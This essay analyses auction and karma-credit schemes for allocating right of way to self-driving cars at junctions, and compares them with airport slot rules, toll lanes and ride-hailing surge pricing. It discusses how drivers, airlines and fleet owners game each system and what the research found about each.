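In Spain, roads are public property, and everyone has an equal right to ordinary driving on them. The authorities may treat road users differently if they have an objective reason, such as a lorry's weight, a car's emissions or whether a driver lives in the street. Santos and colleagues conclude that the auction as designed would violate freedom of movement, because every vehicle must bid more than a reserve price, so none can cross for free. They propose either letting vehicles cross for free after a wait that the manager announces in advance, or providing a free alternative route.

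Elsewhere they write that auction-based junctions do not violate freedom of movement or equality. This claim is consistent only if they mean the corrected design. European law allows a member state to charge drivers for using roads as long as the charge does not discriminate.

Spanish authorities would also have to set a maximum price, which the auction lacks. Santos and colleagues suggest that a junction could close for a while once its reserve price reaches the maximum. That would keep the price down, but drivers with no other route could not cross during the closure, however much they were willing to pay.

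Santos and colleagues describe the auction as neutral because it does not build profiles of its users. However, a bid depends on wealth as well as urgency. A cleaner who will lose a day's pay if she is late may be able to afford only 20 cents, while an executive on his way to lunch bids 50 cents without a thought. The paper raises the possibility of discounts for people with low incomes, disabled drivers and full cars. These would help the cleaner, but they would also give people who don't qualify a reason to claim them falsely.

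A record of bids shows where and when a passenger travelled and how much she would pay to arrive sooner. Santos and colleagues want managers to keep bids and allocations, typically for five years, so that auditors can check for discrimination. The same records could help a regulator detect collusion. But they would be valuable to a thief or a nosy employer, so the case for keeping them is stronger if the operator separates them from passengers' names.

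Santos and colleagues would hold the manager responsible for an accident that happens because it gave two vehicles the same slot. If a vehicle breaks the terms of its reservation, its manufacturer could be responsible. Neither rule covers a false bid that delays other people. Contract law is not ready for such cases either, because the buyer and seller are both programs and the traditional rules on defective consent do not fit them.

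### Four remedies and how people could game them

The table shows how four remedies would affect the bus and the three cars. Reserved capacity here means that every second crossing is for vehicles that cannot bid.

| Remedy | Order | Bus's wait (seconds) | Total waiting cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, bus | 6 | 46 |
| Revenue returned to bus passengers | A, B, C, bus | 6 | 46 |
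| Waiting cap of 4 seconds | A, B, bus, C | 4 | 36 |
| Reserved capacity | A, bus, B, C | 2 | 30 |
| Public agent bidding 6 cents a second | Bus, A, B, C | 0 | 28 |

A public agent is software that bids for people who cannot bid themselves. It gives the best result here because it reports the value of the passengers' time to the manager. Under VCG payments, the bus would owe 18 cents for delaying each of the three cars by 2 seconds.

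Whether the agent reports honestly depends on who pays that bill. Suppose the bus is nearly empty and its passengers' delay is worth 2 cents a second. It should cross third, between B and C, for a total waiting cost of 20 cents. A bus company that paid its own bills would report this honestly, because exaggerating would save 8 cents' worth of waiting but raise its payment from 2 cents to 18. If the city pays, the company can report 6 cents a second at no cost to itself, and the total waiting cost rises to 28 cents. Passenger counters on the doors would limit the exaggeration.

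The agent would have to rely on sensors to detect pedestrians. In the Munich simulation, pedestrians waited less when more of them wanted to cross, because their delays added up. Anyone who could make a sensor count a crowd that was not there would get an earlier green light.

Reserved capacity does not require anyone to estimate the value of a bus passenger's time. Santos and colleagues propose alternating between periods for bidders and periods for ordinary vehicles, with lengths depending on how many of each arrive. A self-driving car could then switch off its transponder and cross for free as an ordinary car. A camera could catch it by checking its number plate against a list of equipped vehicles. Without this check, the cheats would also lengthen the free periods and leave less time for honest bidders.

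A cap on waiting sets a deadline for giving each vehicle the right of way. Mariani and colleagues list as a basic requirement that every vehicle eventually gets it, but "eventually" could mean an hour. If the cap also covers vehicles that could have bid, their owners can save money by waiting. A taxi company could have all its empty cars wait instead of bidding, since they have no passengers to delay. A cap also can't be met in all conditions. If 25 vehicles arrive together and cross one at a time, the last has to wait 48 seconds under any rules.

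Returning the auction revenue would still leave the bus at the back of the queue. The auction collects only 10 cents from the cars, so even if the passengers received all of it, they would be 26 cents worse off than if the bus had crossed first. Payments for recorded delay would also attract people who do not mind being delayed, such as the owner of an old car with time to spare. Cheaper bus fares would avoid that problem, but much of the money would go to passengers who had not been delayed.

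The choice of recipients can also be illegal. Santos and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which the European Court of Justice ruled against a German road charge. Germany had planned matching tax relief for owners of cars registered there, so foreign drivers would have borne the cost.

### Comparison with queues and traffic lights

Supporters of auctions can reply that existing systems also favour some users. A first-come, first-served queue favours whoever arrives early and treats a bus with 30 passengers like a car with one.

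The bus example partly supports them. If the four vehicles crossed in random order, each would wait 3 seconds on average, and the total cost would be 45 cents. The auction that leaves out the bus costs 46 cents, and its total would be lower than random order's if the bus carried 28 passengers or fewer. But in the example, the auction cuts the cost to the cars' passengers from 27 cents to 10 and doubles the cost to the bus passengers from 18 to 36.

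The reply is weaker where an auction would replace traffic lights. The lights at the Munich junction already give priority to buses, and pedestrians get a green phase without paying. These rules favour some people an auction would leave out. A city can also defend bus priority as a way to move more people, which is the kind of objective reason that Spanish law accepts for unequal treatment. It would be harder to defend priority for whoever paid the most.

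A city could also adopt automated control without an auction, as in the Munich simulation. An auction would add information about which passengers are in a hurry, so the city would have to decide whether that information is worth the extra delay for people who cannot bid.

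## Experiments with people: credits and payment for priority

Karma credits are meant to keep passengers' wealth from affecting their bids. All users start with the same number of credits, earn more by letting others go first, and spend them to go first. Users cannot buy or sell them. An executive who outbids a cleaner on Monday has fewer credits left on Tuesday, while the cleaner may have more.

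### Five mornings at one junction

Suppose a nurse and a plumber meet at the same junction every morning, and one of them has to wait. Waiting costs either of them 1 cent on an ordinary day and 5 cents on an urgent one. Each starts with 8 credits. The higher bidder crosses first and pays its bid to the other, and a coin toss settles ties. Each car's agent bids half its credits, rounded down, on urgent days and nothing on ordinary days.

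| Morning | Who is in a hurry | Nurse's bid | Plumber's bid | Crosses first | Nurse's credits afterwards | Plumber's credits afterwards | Waiting cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nurse | 4 | 0 | Nurse | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | Plumber | 0 | 6 | Plumber | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Neither | 0 | 0 | Plumber (coin toss) | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | Both | 5 | 3 | Nurse | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| 5 | Plumber | 0 | 5 | Plumber | 10 | 6 | 1 |

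Waiting costs the nurse and the plumber a total of 9 cents over the five mornings, compared with an average of 15 cents if they had tossed a coin every time. The nurse's share falls from 6.5 cents to 3, and the plumber's from 8.5 to 6.

The nurse wins on the fourth morning because she has more credits, including 6 that she earned by yielding on the second. If her agent had pretended on the third morning that she was in a hurry, it would have bid 5 credits and saved her 1 cent of waiting. On the fourth morning it would then have had only 5 credits left, bid 2 of them and lost to the plumber's bid of 5, costing her 5 cents.

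### What the models predict

Credits let drivers trade favours even if they never meet again, because a different driver can return the favour. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) simulated 200 cars that met in random pairs at junctions and could hold up to 12 credits each. The penalty for delay was 3 units in half of a car's meetings and zero in the others.

They looked for equilibria, bidding rules that no car can improve on by changing its own bids alone. In equilibrium, a car with nothing to lose by waiting bids zero. An urgent car's bid depends on δ, the weight its principal gives to the next meeting. The car bids everything it has if δ is zero and saves more for later as δ rises.

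When δ was 0.4 or more, the equilibrium had a lower average delay cost than a simple rule under which every urgent car bids 1 credit. At δ = 0.85, the average cost and its spread across cars were very close to what a central controller achieved when told which cars were urgent. Censi and colleagues were less sure of their results at 0.9 and above, where the calculation may not have converged.

The 1-credit rule is honest because a car's bid shows exactly whether the car is urgent. But the rule is not an equilibrium, and strategic bidding often works better for the group because cars adjust their bids to the credits they hold. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* accordingly lists karma as efficient but not incentive-compatible.

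Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, argue that this matters less with credits than with money. Credits have no use outside the scheme, so their value to a user depends on how many she has and how often she expects to be in a hurry. Even a truthful bid would therefore reflect only imperfectly how urgent her trip is today. In one of their examples, a car with few credits and an airport trip expected tomorrow bids nothing today.

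They prove that a stable equilibrium exists, in which the bidding rule and the distribution of credits sustain each other. They leave open whether it is unique and whether users would learn to play it.

The payment rule matters most when users don't care about the future. In that case, if the winner pays the other car, one car ends up with all the credits and the rest cross in random order. Paying into a pool that the operator divides among all users prevents this, but it requires a central account. When users are far-sighted, both rules come close to the best possible result.

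A newer version, *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), covers resources with room for several winners, who all pay the lowest winning bid. If a priority lane has three places and the bids are 7, 5, 4 and 2, the three highest bidders pay 4 credits each. At a junction with one place, the winner pays its own bid, as in a pay-as-bid auction.

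Credits also limit what a user can gain by always being in a hurry. In one calculation by Elokda and colleagues, most users were urgent 10% of the time, but a tenth of users were urgent half the time. A controller with access to everyone's urgency gave this tenth priority in 68% of their meetings. Under karma, they got it in 43.6%, compared with 50.7% for everyone else. This protects the scheme against people who exaggerate, but it also disadvantages a district nurse who really does have urgent calls every other day. The operator could give her more credits, but then other people would have a reason to claim they need more too.

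### Ways to game credits

Hoarding gives patient users an advantage. Elokda and colleagues modelled a population in which half the users had a δ of 0.99 and half had a δ of 0.7. The patient half bid slightly less, built up far more credits and went first somewhat more often. A tax of 0.5% of the square of each balance evened this out. The tax takes half a credit from someone with 10 credits and 2 credits from someone with 20. A cap on balances, like the limit of 12 in Censi's simulation, also restrains hoarding.

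In the extreme case where everyone valued the future as much as the present, hoarding would hurt the hoarders too. Urgent users with credits would bid 1, however many they held, and a large share of urgent users would have none to bid. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012) studies scrip, a private currency that users earn by providing services to each other, and recommends that designers issue more when some users hoard.

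If every new account comes with free credits, users can gain credits immediately by creating false identities, as *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) points out. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) removes that gain by giving newcomers no credits. At a junction, a newcomer would then be unable to bid even if her first trip were urgent.

It also would not protect a pool that pays every account an equal share, because an owner could invent accounts to collect extra shares, just as they could invent cars to collect refunds. The ban on transfers would not stop this if the owner's car could use a different account for each trip, so the operator would have to tie each account to a number plate.

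A ban on selling credits is hard to enforce when the winner pays the other car directly. A driver with 6 credits to sell could meet the buyer at a quiet junction and bid 6 against the buyer's zero in exchange for cash. Paying into a pool prevents this because the buyer would receive only a small share of the 6 credits, but a driver could still take cash to bid zero against a particular car. Elokda and colleagues object to officially tradable credits because wealthy users keep their advantage, and a black market would restore it.

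Credits become worthless to a user once she leaves the scheme, so her agent should spend them all on her last few trips, even if those trips aren't urgent. Cars with a better reason to hurry may then have to wait. Turnover can also cause inflation. Suppose 100 users hold an average of 10 credits. If 20 of them spend everything and leave, and 20 newcomers receive 10 credits each, the average rises to 12. An owner who can leave and rejoin under a new name can repeatedly spend all her credits and receive new ones.

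Collusion may be less harmful with credits than with money. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* finds that it is almost entirely beneficial when prices are fixed, because members of a group can help one who has run out of credits. However, it can crash the system if there are already a lot of credits in circulation. The result may not apply to karma auctions, where bids set the prices and a group could also agree to bid low.

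### Four hundred people bidding karma

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, ran the first controlled experiment on karma. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them into 20 groups of 20. Each participant started with 9 credits and could hold up to 18. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired participants at random and privately told each one how urgent the round was. Both then bid credits. The higher bidder scored points equal to her urgency and paid her bid into a pool, which the software shared equally. Participants earned more money for higher scores, with average earnings of $9.61.

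Half the groups had frequent, moderate urgency, worth 5 points in half of the rounds and 1 point in the rest. The others had rare, severe urgency, worth 9 points in a quarter of the rounds and 1 point in the rest. Under each pattern, some groups could bid any number of credits, while others had to bid either nothing or half their balance.

The table compares the groups' scores with the expected scores under random allocation. The last column shows the gain if the more urgent player had won every round. Equilibrium bidding would achieve nearly all of that gain.

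| Urgency | Bids allowed | Average gain | Average gain without dropouts | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, moderate | Nothing or half | 5.1% | 10.6% | 33% |
| Frequent, moderate | Any | 5.4% | 9.7% | 33% |
| Rare, severe | Nothing or half | 10.7% | 15.5% | 50% |
| Rare, severe | Any | 8.3% | 11.5% | 50% |

Scores improved in 19 of the 20 groups, but the groups achieved only about 15% to 21% of the possible gain. Part of the shortfall came from the 23 players who stopped responding, because the software bid zero for them. Excluding their scores somewhat overstates karma's benefit, because the other players won easy rounds against them. Results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of bidding.

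Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants did better under karma than under random allocation. They ranked participants by gain and compared each tenth with the same tenth in a simulation of random allocation, so the figure does not mean that 90% beat the average score expected from random allocation. The second-lowest tenth, for example, had a median score 13% below that average, but it counts as doing better because the same tenth in the simulation was 20% below. Only the lowest tenth, which included most of the dropouts, did worse under karma. The top half of participants gained an average of 24% to 32%, depending on the treatment.

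The most common mistake was to bid too much when little was at stake. The median bid was 3 credits in low-urgency rounds and 4 in high-urgency rounds. The lowest-scoring tenth of participants bid about the same in both. Most people who ended with a loss had bid too little in urgent rounds.

Participants whose bids were off by an average of 1 credit still came close to the equilibrium gain, and those off by 2 got about half of it. In an extra session, 28 graduate students from a game theory class had a median individual gain of 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants who played the same version. This suggests that the rules work and that most of the shortfall came from inexperience and inattention.

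The overbidding was an error rather than manipulation, since it wasted the bidder's own credits and gave some rounds to the less urgent player.

The experiment provides little evidence about strategic manipulation. Participants could not trade credits or send messages, and the researchers admitted only one person from each block of internet addresses to keep out duplicates. Everyone knew the game would last 50 rounds, but gains were about the same in both halves. However, a burst of spending in the last few rounds might not show up in that comparison.

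The dropouts never bid but kept receiving their share of the pool, so their balances rose to the cap of 18. This was an unplanned test of idle accounts, and a fake account would fill up in the same way.

One similar scheme already operates in the United States, where food banks bid "shares" for donated food and the system redistributes the spent shares at the end of each day. According to Elokda and colleagues, the economist Canice Prendergast found that this increased participation and helped distribute donations. Food banks are a small group of known organizations that stay in the scheme for years, so false identities and last-minute spending are much less of a threat there than they would be among a city's cars.

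### Paying strangers in a queue

Karma automatically gives people credits for yielding, but experiments with ordinary queues suggest that many people would rather not be paid. In *A Market for Time Fairness and Efficiency in Waiting Lines*, Oberholzer-Gee (2006) had strangers offer randomly chosen customers up to $10 to let them cut in. Most customers agreed, and higher offers made them more likely to agree, but only a small minority took the money.

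People who refused the money were probably still persuaded by a larger offer because it convinced them that the stranger was in a real hurry. Oberholzer-Gee found that people cared about efficiency in this sense, and also felt obliged not to profit when too many people wanted the same thing.

That combination is easy to exploit. Someone who expects most people to refuse the cash can offer $10 every time, even when not in a hurry, and will seldom have to pay. If the offers became routine, people would presumably stop believing them or start taking the money.

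*Trading places* (El Haji and Onderstal, 2019) compared two formal ways to trade positions in a laboratory queue. In the first, whoever serves the queue auctions the next turn and shares the winning bid among the customers still waiting. If three people are waiting and one bids 60 cents to go next, the other two get 30 cents each. In the second, each new arrival can bargain with the people already in the queue, one at a time.

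El Haji and Onderstal show that the first method has an equilibrium that puts customers in the most efficient order and that the second does not. The second method resembles the swaps between cars A and B described earlier, in which the owner of a place has a reason to exaggerate its value. People can exploit the first method by inventing customers, as they can with the equal refunds at a junction.

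In one part of the experiment, the researchers assigned each participant a cost of waiting, so they could measure the gains exactly. In another, the auction decided the order in which participants could leave the laboratory, so they actually had to wait. They voted on which of the two auctions to use and rated both for fairness on a five-point scale. The researchers concluded that customers can benefit from auctions that let them trade places.

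These auctions compensate the people who wait, whereas in many commercial schemes the company keeps the money. Frazelle and Katok, in *Paid Priority in Service Systems Theory and Experiments*, quote a Disney customer who was angry that "only the richer class" could have a magical day with their children. They also describe field experiments in which a ride-hailing company benefited from giving vouchers to customers after unusually long waits. Karma avoids the complaint about wealth and compensates people for waiting, but it would not satisfy someone who believes arriving first entitles her to her place.

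### What would change with software agents

Bidding errors are the easiest problem for software to fix. An agent does not get bored after 20 rounds, and it can calculate how much to save. Elokda and colleagues suggest that a person might decide only whether a trip is worth bidding for and leave the amount to a bot. The game theory students' results are probably a better guide than the online participants' to what such agents could achieve.

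This depends on the agent knowing when its passenger is in a hurry. The lowest-scoring participants bid about the same amount regardless of urgency, and an agent that couldn't see its passenger's schedule would have to do the same, however well it calculated. In simulations of the experiment, taking turns did about as well as random allocation because it also ignores urgency.

Agents that calculate better than people would also make gaming more common. Few people would work out the best moment to empty an account before moving house, or keep track of which of six accounts had the most credits. An agent could do both with almost no effort. The finding that ordinary people did not ruin a karma scheme in 50 rounds is therefore weak evidence that capable agents would not.

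Fairness norms are harder to predict. Censi and colleagues point out that human drivers often yield because they like being kind to people in a hurry, but self-driving cars have no such motive unless someone gives them one. An agent told to save its passenger time and money would take the $10 in Oberholzer-Gee's queue and might refuse to yield without the payment. An agent that copied its passenger's habits would probably let the stranger in for free, which would please many passengers but expose them to the false offers described above.

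The software's maker would have to choose between these two agents or let the passenger choose. In an ordinary queue, a person can see who is asking and decide whether to be generous. At a junction, bidding takes a second or two, so the passenger would have to decide in advance how to treat strangers she will never see. Her behaviour in a shop queue may be a poor guide to the setting she would pick.

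## Observation of working systems: airports, toll lanes, ride-hailing and drones

Airlines have competed for landing slots for decades. A landing slot is permission to use a runway during a particular interval, much like a vehicle's reservation at a junction. An airline resembles a fleet owner because it reports for several flights and cares about all of them. Airports therefore offer the longest record of how rival owners behave when a shared manager depends on their reports. Toll lanes, ride-hailing and drone traffic provide shorter records of other kinds of gaming.

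### Why airlines hid their delays

When fog or storms reduce the number of planes that can land at a US airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later arrival slot. Schummer and Vohra (2013), in *Assignment of Arrival Slots*, give the example of an airport that normally lands 60 flights an hour but can now land only 30. The FAA replaces 60 one-minute slots with 30 two-minute slots and has to decide who gets them.

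Until the late 1990s, it gave priority according to when the airlines said their flights could leave. If an airline honestly reported that a flight was delayed, the flight could then be delayed again. For example, four flights might be due five minutes apart at an airport that can now accept only one every ten minutes. Flight 3 has a mechanical fault and cannot arrive before 12:20.

| Flight | Scheduled arrival | Slot if flight 3's airline hides the fault | Slot if it reports the fault |
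|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| 2 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| 3 | 12:10 | 12:20 | 12:30 |
| 4 | 12:15 | 12:30 | 12:20 |

If the airline does not report the fault on flight 3, mechanics can fix the plane while it waits for the weather, and it lands 10 minutes late. If the airline reports the fault, the flight drops behind flight 4 and lands 20 minutes late. Airlines called this the double penalty. According to an FAA description that Schummer and Vohra quote, airlines "would simply not send in information" that would hurt them. The greater waste came from flights that could not use their slots at all, since the FAA did not find out in time to give those slots to anyone else.

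To remedy this, the FAA stopped using the reports to allocate slots. Under rationing by schedule, the flight that was third in the original timetable gets the third new slot, whatever has happened to it since. The information that airlines supply does not affect the allocation, according to NEXTOR (2002), a university research centre for aviation. Flight 3 gets the 12:20 slot whether or not its airline reports the fault, so the airline loses nothing by reporting it.

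An airline that cancels a flight also keeps the slot and may move another of its own flights into it. If none of its flights can arrive that early, a further step called compression finds a use for the slot and compensates the airline for giving it up.

Suppose an airline cancels its flight in the 12:00 slot. Its next flight holds the 12:20 slot and cannot arrive before 12:10. A rival's flight holds the 12:10 slot and could land at 12:00. Compression moves the rival's flight to 12:00 and the first airline's next flight to 12:10, so both land ten minutes earlier.

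The full procedure starts with the earliest empty slot and fills it with a later flight from the airline that owns the slot. If the owner has no flight that could use the slot, the earliest later flight from any airline that could use it moves up instead, and the owner receives the slot that flight vacated. The procedure repeats this with each newly empty slot until no flight can use the slots that remain.

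### Results of the new rules

The FAA began testing the new rules at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998 and later extended them to other airports. *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) covers the first 18 months, when the FAA ran compression 1,385 times at 21 airports. Compression cut the delay assigned to flights on the ground by an average of 12.7%, or about 3.2 million minutes in total. The reduction ranged from 7.5% in Atlanta to 18.2% in Boston.

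Ball and colleagues estimated that airlines could have achieved about half of this saving by rearranging their own flights. The other half, worth roughly $40 million at $25 a minute, required exchanges between competitors. They did not establish how much of the time saved on the ground was lost to extra waiting in the air.

Airlines also gave earlier notice of cancellations. On average, the FAA learned of a cancelled flight 48 minutes before its scheduled departure. Without the airlines' new messages, it would have learned 29 minutes after. (The text attributes this 77-minute improvement to San Francisco in one place and Newark in another.) An earlier assessment, *Collaborative Decision Making for Air Traffic Management* by Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (1998), quotes an air traffic specialist who considered better information about cancellations the reform's greatest benefit.

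The 77 minutes may reflect easier reporting as well as better incentives, because the reform also gave airlines a new way to report cancellations. Before it, an airline could tell the FAA's command centre about a cancellation only by telephone or by sending a message that substituted one flight for another. The comparison calculates when the FAA would have known about the same cancelled flights with and without the new messages, so it cannot separate airlines that had been hiding cancellations from those that had found reporting them too much trouble.

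It is similarly hard to tell how much the trial improved forecasts of departure times. On days with a ground delay programme in San Francisco, the average error over the six hours before departure fell from 28.8 minutes in January 1998 to 26.0 in June 1999. But errors had started to fall before the trial began, and airlines had started sending data several months before it. These results are consistent with the theory that the double penalty had kept airlines from sharing information, but they don't show how much of the withholding it explains.

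### What airlines can still gain

Schummer and Vohra proved that under compression an airline cannot gain by misreporting when its flights could arrive. If it claims too late a time, the flight keeps the same slot or gets a worse one. If it claims too early a time, the only possible change is that the flight gets a slot it cannot reach.

The proof counts an airline as better off only if at least one of its flights moves up and none moves down. It also leaves out the airline's right to swap its own flights afterwards. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) shows that this right can allow an airline to gain by lying.

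In their example, slot 1 is empty and its owner has no other flights. Airline X has a plane in slot 2 that cannot land any earlier and a more urgent one in slot 4 that could land in slot 1. Airline Y has a plane in slot 3 that could also use slot 1. If everyone is honest, Y's plane moves to slot 1 and X's urgent plane moves up to slot 3. X then swaps its two planes, so that the urgent one lands in slot 2 and the other in slot 3.

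If X instead claims that its less urgent plane could land in slot 1, it gets slots 1 and 3 and uses slot 1 for its urgent plane. The urgent plane lands one slot earlier than under honest reporting, the other loses nothing, and Y's plane lands one slot later. The less urgent plane never has to make the impossible arrival in slot 1, so the lie may never be discovered.

An airline can benefit from hiding an empty slot even without such a swap. It keeps a cancelled flight on the schedule, or enters a dummy flight, so that nobody else can use the slot. Schummer and Vohra call this slot destruction. In one of their examples, X holds the empty slots 1 and 3, and Y holds the empty slot 2. The table shows where each remaining flight lands.

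| Flight | Earliest slot it can use | Slot before compression | Slot if X releases slot 1 | Slot if X hides slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's only flight | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Y's first flight | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Y's second flight | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Z's only flight | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

When X releases slot 1, compression gives it to Y's second flight and gives X slot 7 in return, but slot 7 is useless to X. When X hides slot 1, Y's second flight takes slot 2 instead. Z's flight then moves into X's other empty slot and leaves X slot 4, the earliest that X's flight can use. X gains one place, and each of the other three flights loses one.

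To plan this, X has to know where its rivals' flights are and when they could land. The reform made that easier, because the airlines now see the same data as the FAA's specialists and have software to model a programme in advance. A 1996 government memo had already raised the possibility of dummy flights and the question of whether the system could detect an airline holding a slot without using it.

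Kellogg Insight, a magazine of the business school where Schummer works, suggests that such a brief gain would not be worth the exposure and punishment. That is plausible for an airline that did it every week, but less so for one that announces a real cancellation half an hour late on a stormy afternoon, when delays are widespread. Schummer and Vohra left it to later research to determine how often real programmes offer the opportunity.

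A better algorithm can remove this incentive, but Schummer and Abizada prove that doing so requires a tradeoff. Any rule that finds every mutually beneficial rearrangement and never leaves an airline worse off than it started can be manipulated in three ways. An airline can gain by delaying a flight on purpose, misstating how costly a delay would be, or hiding an empty slot.

One proposed rule gives up some beneficial trades. It offers every slot first to the airline that owns it. Slots the owner has no use for go to other airlines in a fixed order of priority, and an airline that receives a better slot may give back one it holds. Each airline then arranges its own flights as it likes. Under this rule, no airline can gain by postponing a cancellation, and cancelling a flight never makes any other flight later. An airline can still sometimes gain by exaggerating a delay, but only by making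 another of its own flights land later.

### Flights flown to keep a slot

At the busiest airports, airlines also need long-term slots that let them run the same service every season. An airline that uses a slot at least 80% of the time can usually keep it for the next equivalent season. The rule is meant to stop airlines from holding slots they don't need, but it also gives them a reason to fly nearly empty planes.

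Suppose an airline holds a daily slot for a 180-day season and must use it on 144 days (80%) to keep it, but demand justifies only 130 flights. If each extra flight loses $10,000, keeping the slot costs $140,000. The airline will pay that if the slot is worth more to it, and part of the value may come from keeping out a rival. With a 90% threshold, it would need 32 extra flights, at a cost of $320,000. It might then give up the slot to someone with a better use for it, or make 32 nearly empty flights, so a stricter rule can reduce hoarding and still increase waste.

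In the United States, airlines may apply the 80% requirement to a pool of slots. An airline with ten slots in a pool can leave two unused all season, but a newcomer with a single slot has to use it 80% of the time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this in 2012. GAO's *Slot-Controlled Airports* also reports that flights at the slot-controlled airports were 75% more likely than flights at other airports of similar size to use aircraft with fewer than 100 seats. Small planes are a cheap way to keep many slots in use, but airlines would also choose them if business travellers in New York and Washington wanted frequent departures, so the figure is only suggestive evidence that airlines use small planes to hold slots.

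GAO recommended applying the rule to each slot separately, and the recommendation was still open in March 2024. But *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that the FAA has since extended a temporary relaxation of the rule in New York because of a shortage of air traffic controllers.

The best-known allegations concern "ghost flights" during the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Union suspended the rule in March 2020, which the European Commission said was partly to avoid empty flights flown only to keep slots. The rule later returned with a threshold of 50%. Lufthansa then said its group would fly 18,000 empty flights over one winter because of slot rules, as reported in The Independent's *Nearly 500 empty ‘ghost flights’ take off from UK each month*.

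The Commission disputed this. Fortune (2022) reported in January that European air traffic was at 77% of its 2019 level, well above what the threshold required, and that airlines could claim an exemption when governments restricted travel. Lufthansa replied that claiming the exemption was slow and bureaucratic. The airline stood to gain from a looser rule, and its figure was partly an argument for one.

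British data weaken the case further. Heathrow alone had 4,910 nearly empty international departures between March 2020 and September 2021. But the UK had suspended the rule during the pandemic and did not bring it back until October 2021, as Fortune (2022) reported in March. When the rule returned, at 50%, the monthly number of such flights did not change. If airlines had been flying mainly to save their slots, the number should have been low during the suspension and risen afterwards. Some of the planes carried freight or were on their way to collect stranded travellers, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *More than 1,500 ‘ghost flights’ left Mancester airport during covid-19 pandemic*, so the count alone does not show why the planes flew.

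### Cancelling just enough in Sydney

The same rule also lets an airline schedule more flights than it means to operate, cancel up to a fifth of them, and keep every slot. The company that runs Sydney Airport has accused airlines of this for years. It told a parliamentary inquiry that there was "no cost to hold a slot, and no cost to cancel a slot". At the time, the board of the body that allocated the slots included members from Qantas and Virgin, the two largest domestic airlines.

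According to *Chapter 8* of the Parliament of Australia's inquiry report, Qantas cancelled 8.3% of its flights between Sydney and Melbourne in June 2023, and Virgin cancelled 10.3%. Rex, a small competitor that said it flew the same planes in the same weather, reported cancelling 0.7% on that route. In the same month, Qantas cancelled 11.5% of its flights between Sydney and Canberra, against an average of 3.1% for the airport.

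Qantas and Virgin denied any gaming. Qantas said that bad weather and a shortage of controllers had reduced the airport's capacity on 17 of the 30 days in June. It also said that cancelling one Sydney flight was often better than delaying it, because a late plane disrupts flights across the network for the rest of the day. This argument has some merit, because an airline with a departure every half hour can put passengers on the next plane, so it loses less by cancelling than Rex would. A high cancellation rate could therefore come from protecting slots or from protecting the timetable. On the Canberra route, Qantas cancelled so many flights that it lost slots, which an airline carefully hoarding them would have avoided.

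Rex wanted to raise the threshold to 90%, and the airport company suggested 95%. An official review in 2021 had rejected a stricter test for domestic flights because "the evidence is not there to justify this". Australia chose to collect more evidence and punish individual abuses. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Ensuring a fairer, more competitive Sydney Airport* announced four new civil penalties for slot misuse, of up to 99,000 Australian dollars per offence. The version of the *Sydney Airport Demand Management Act 1997* in force from October 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) includes a penalty for failing to use an allocated slot.

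ACL, the airport's new slot manager, reports in *Use it or lose it at Sydney Airport* that airlines flew 90% of their slots in the six months to 28 March 2026. Another 5% went unflown for valid reasons, such as the closure of airspace during the war with Iran. Qantas, Virgin and Jetstar used nearly all of their slots, while Tianjin Airlines kept the automatic right to only 33% of its slots.

No major airport had published such detailed data before, so there is no earlier season to compare with these figures. They could mean that the penalties work or that hoarding was never as common as Rex believed. They also show that airport reservations are imprecise. More than a quarter of the flights missed their slot window, which was 15 or 30 minutes wide. Most of these were late because of delays on earlier flights, so a manager that punished every missed slot would mostly be punishing airlines for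 bad luck.

### Passengers who are not in the car

Some American toll lanes let cars with enough people travel free or at a discount. Around Washington, for example, a driver can declare a car pool of three or more by setting a switch on a transponder. A driver travelling alone can set the same switch and avoid the toll.

Unlike a false delay cost, this misreport can be checked by anyone who looks into the car, so deterrence depends on how often someone looks. With a toll of $6 and a fine of $300, cheating saves money on average if the chance of being caught is below 2%. Many of these lanes raise the toll as traffic builds up. At $18, the same fine deters a driver only if the chance of being caught is at least 6%. A fixed fine therefore deters least when the lane is busiest and an extra car does the most harm.

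To catch false declarations, toll-lane operators usually rely on patrol officers who can see which cars have declared a car pool, and some have tested cameras that count the people inside. Both make errors, and may flag an honest family because they missed a child asleep on the back seat. Some false declarations are also accidental, as when a driver forgets to reset the switch after dropping off two colleagues.

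Published violation rates also depend heavily on the denominator. If 1,000 cars use a lane, 300 declare a car pool and 90 of those contain only the driver, the violation rate is 9% of all cars but 30% of declared car pools. The 30% rate is better for judging whether the operator can trust the declaration, and the 9% rate is better for judging how much violators add to traffic. The number of fines is a poor substitute for either rate because it rises when the police put more officers on the road.

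A junction that gave discounts to full cars, as Santos and colleagues suggested, would have the same problem. A self-driving car could count its passengers with seat sensors, but the junction manager would have to trust software that acts for the person who benefits from a high count.

### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing apps raise fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand. The higher fare is meant to attract more drivers, but drivers already there can create the shortage themselves. At Reagan National Airport, near Washington, waiting drivers reportedly switched off their apps together shortly before planes landed, waited for the fare to rise, and switched them on again.

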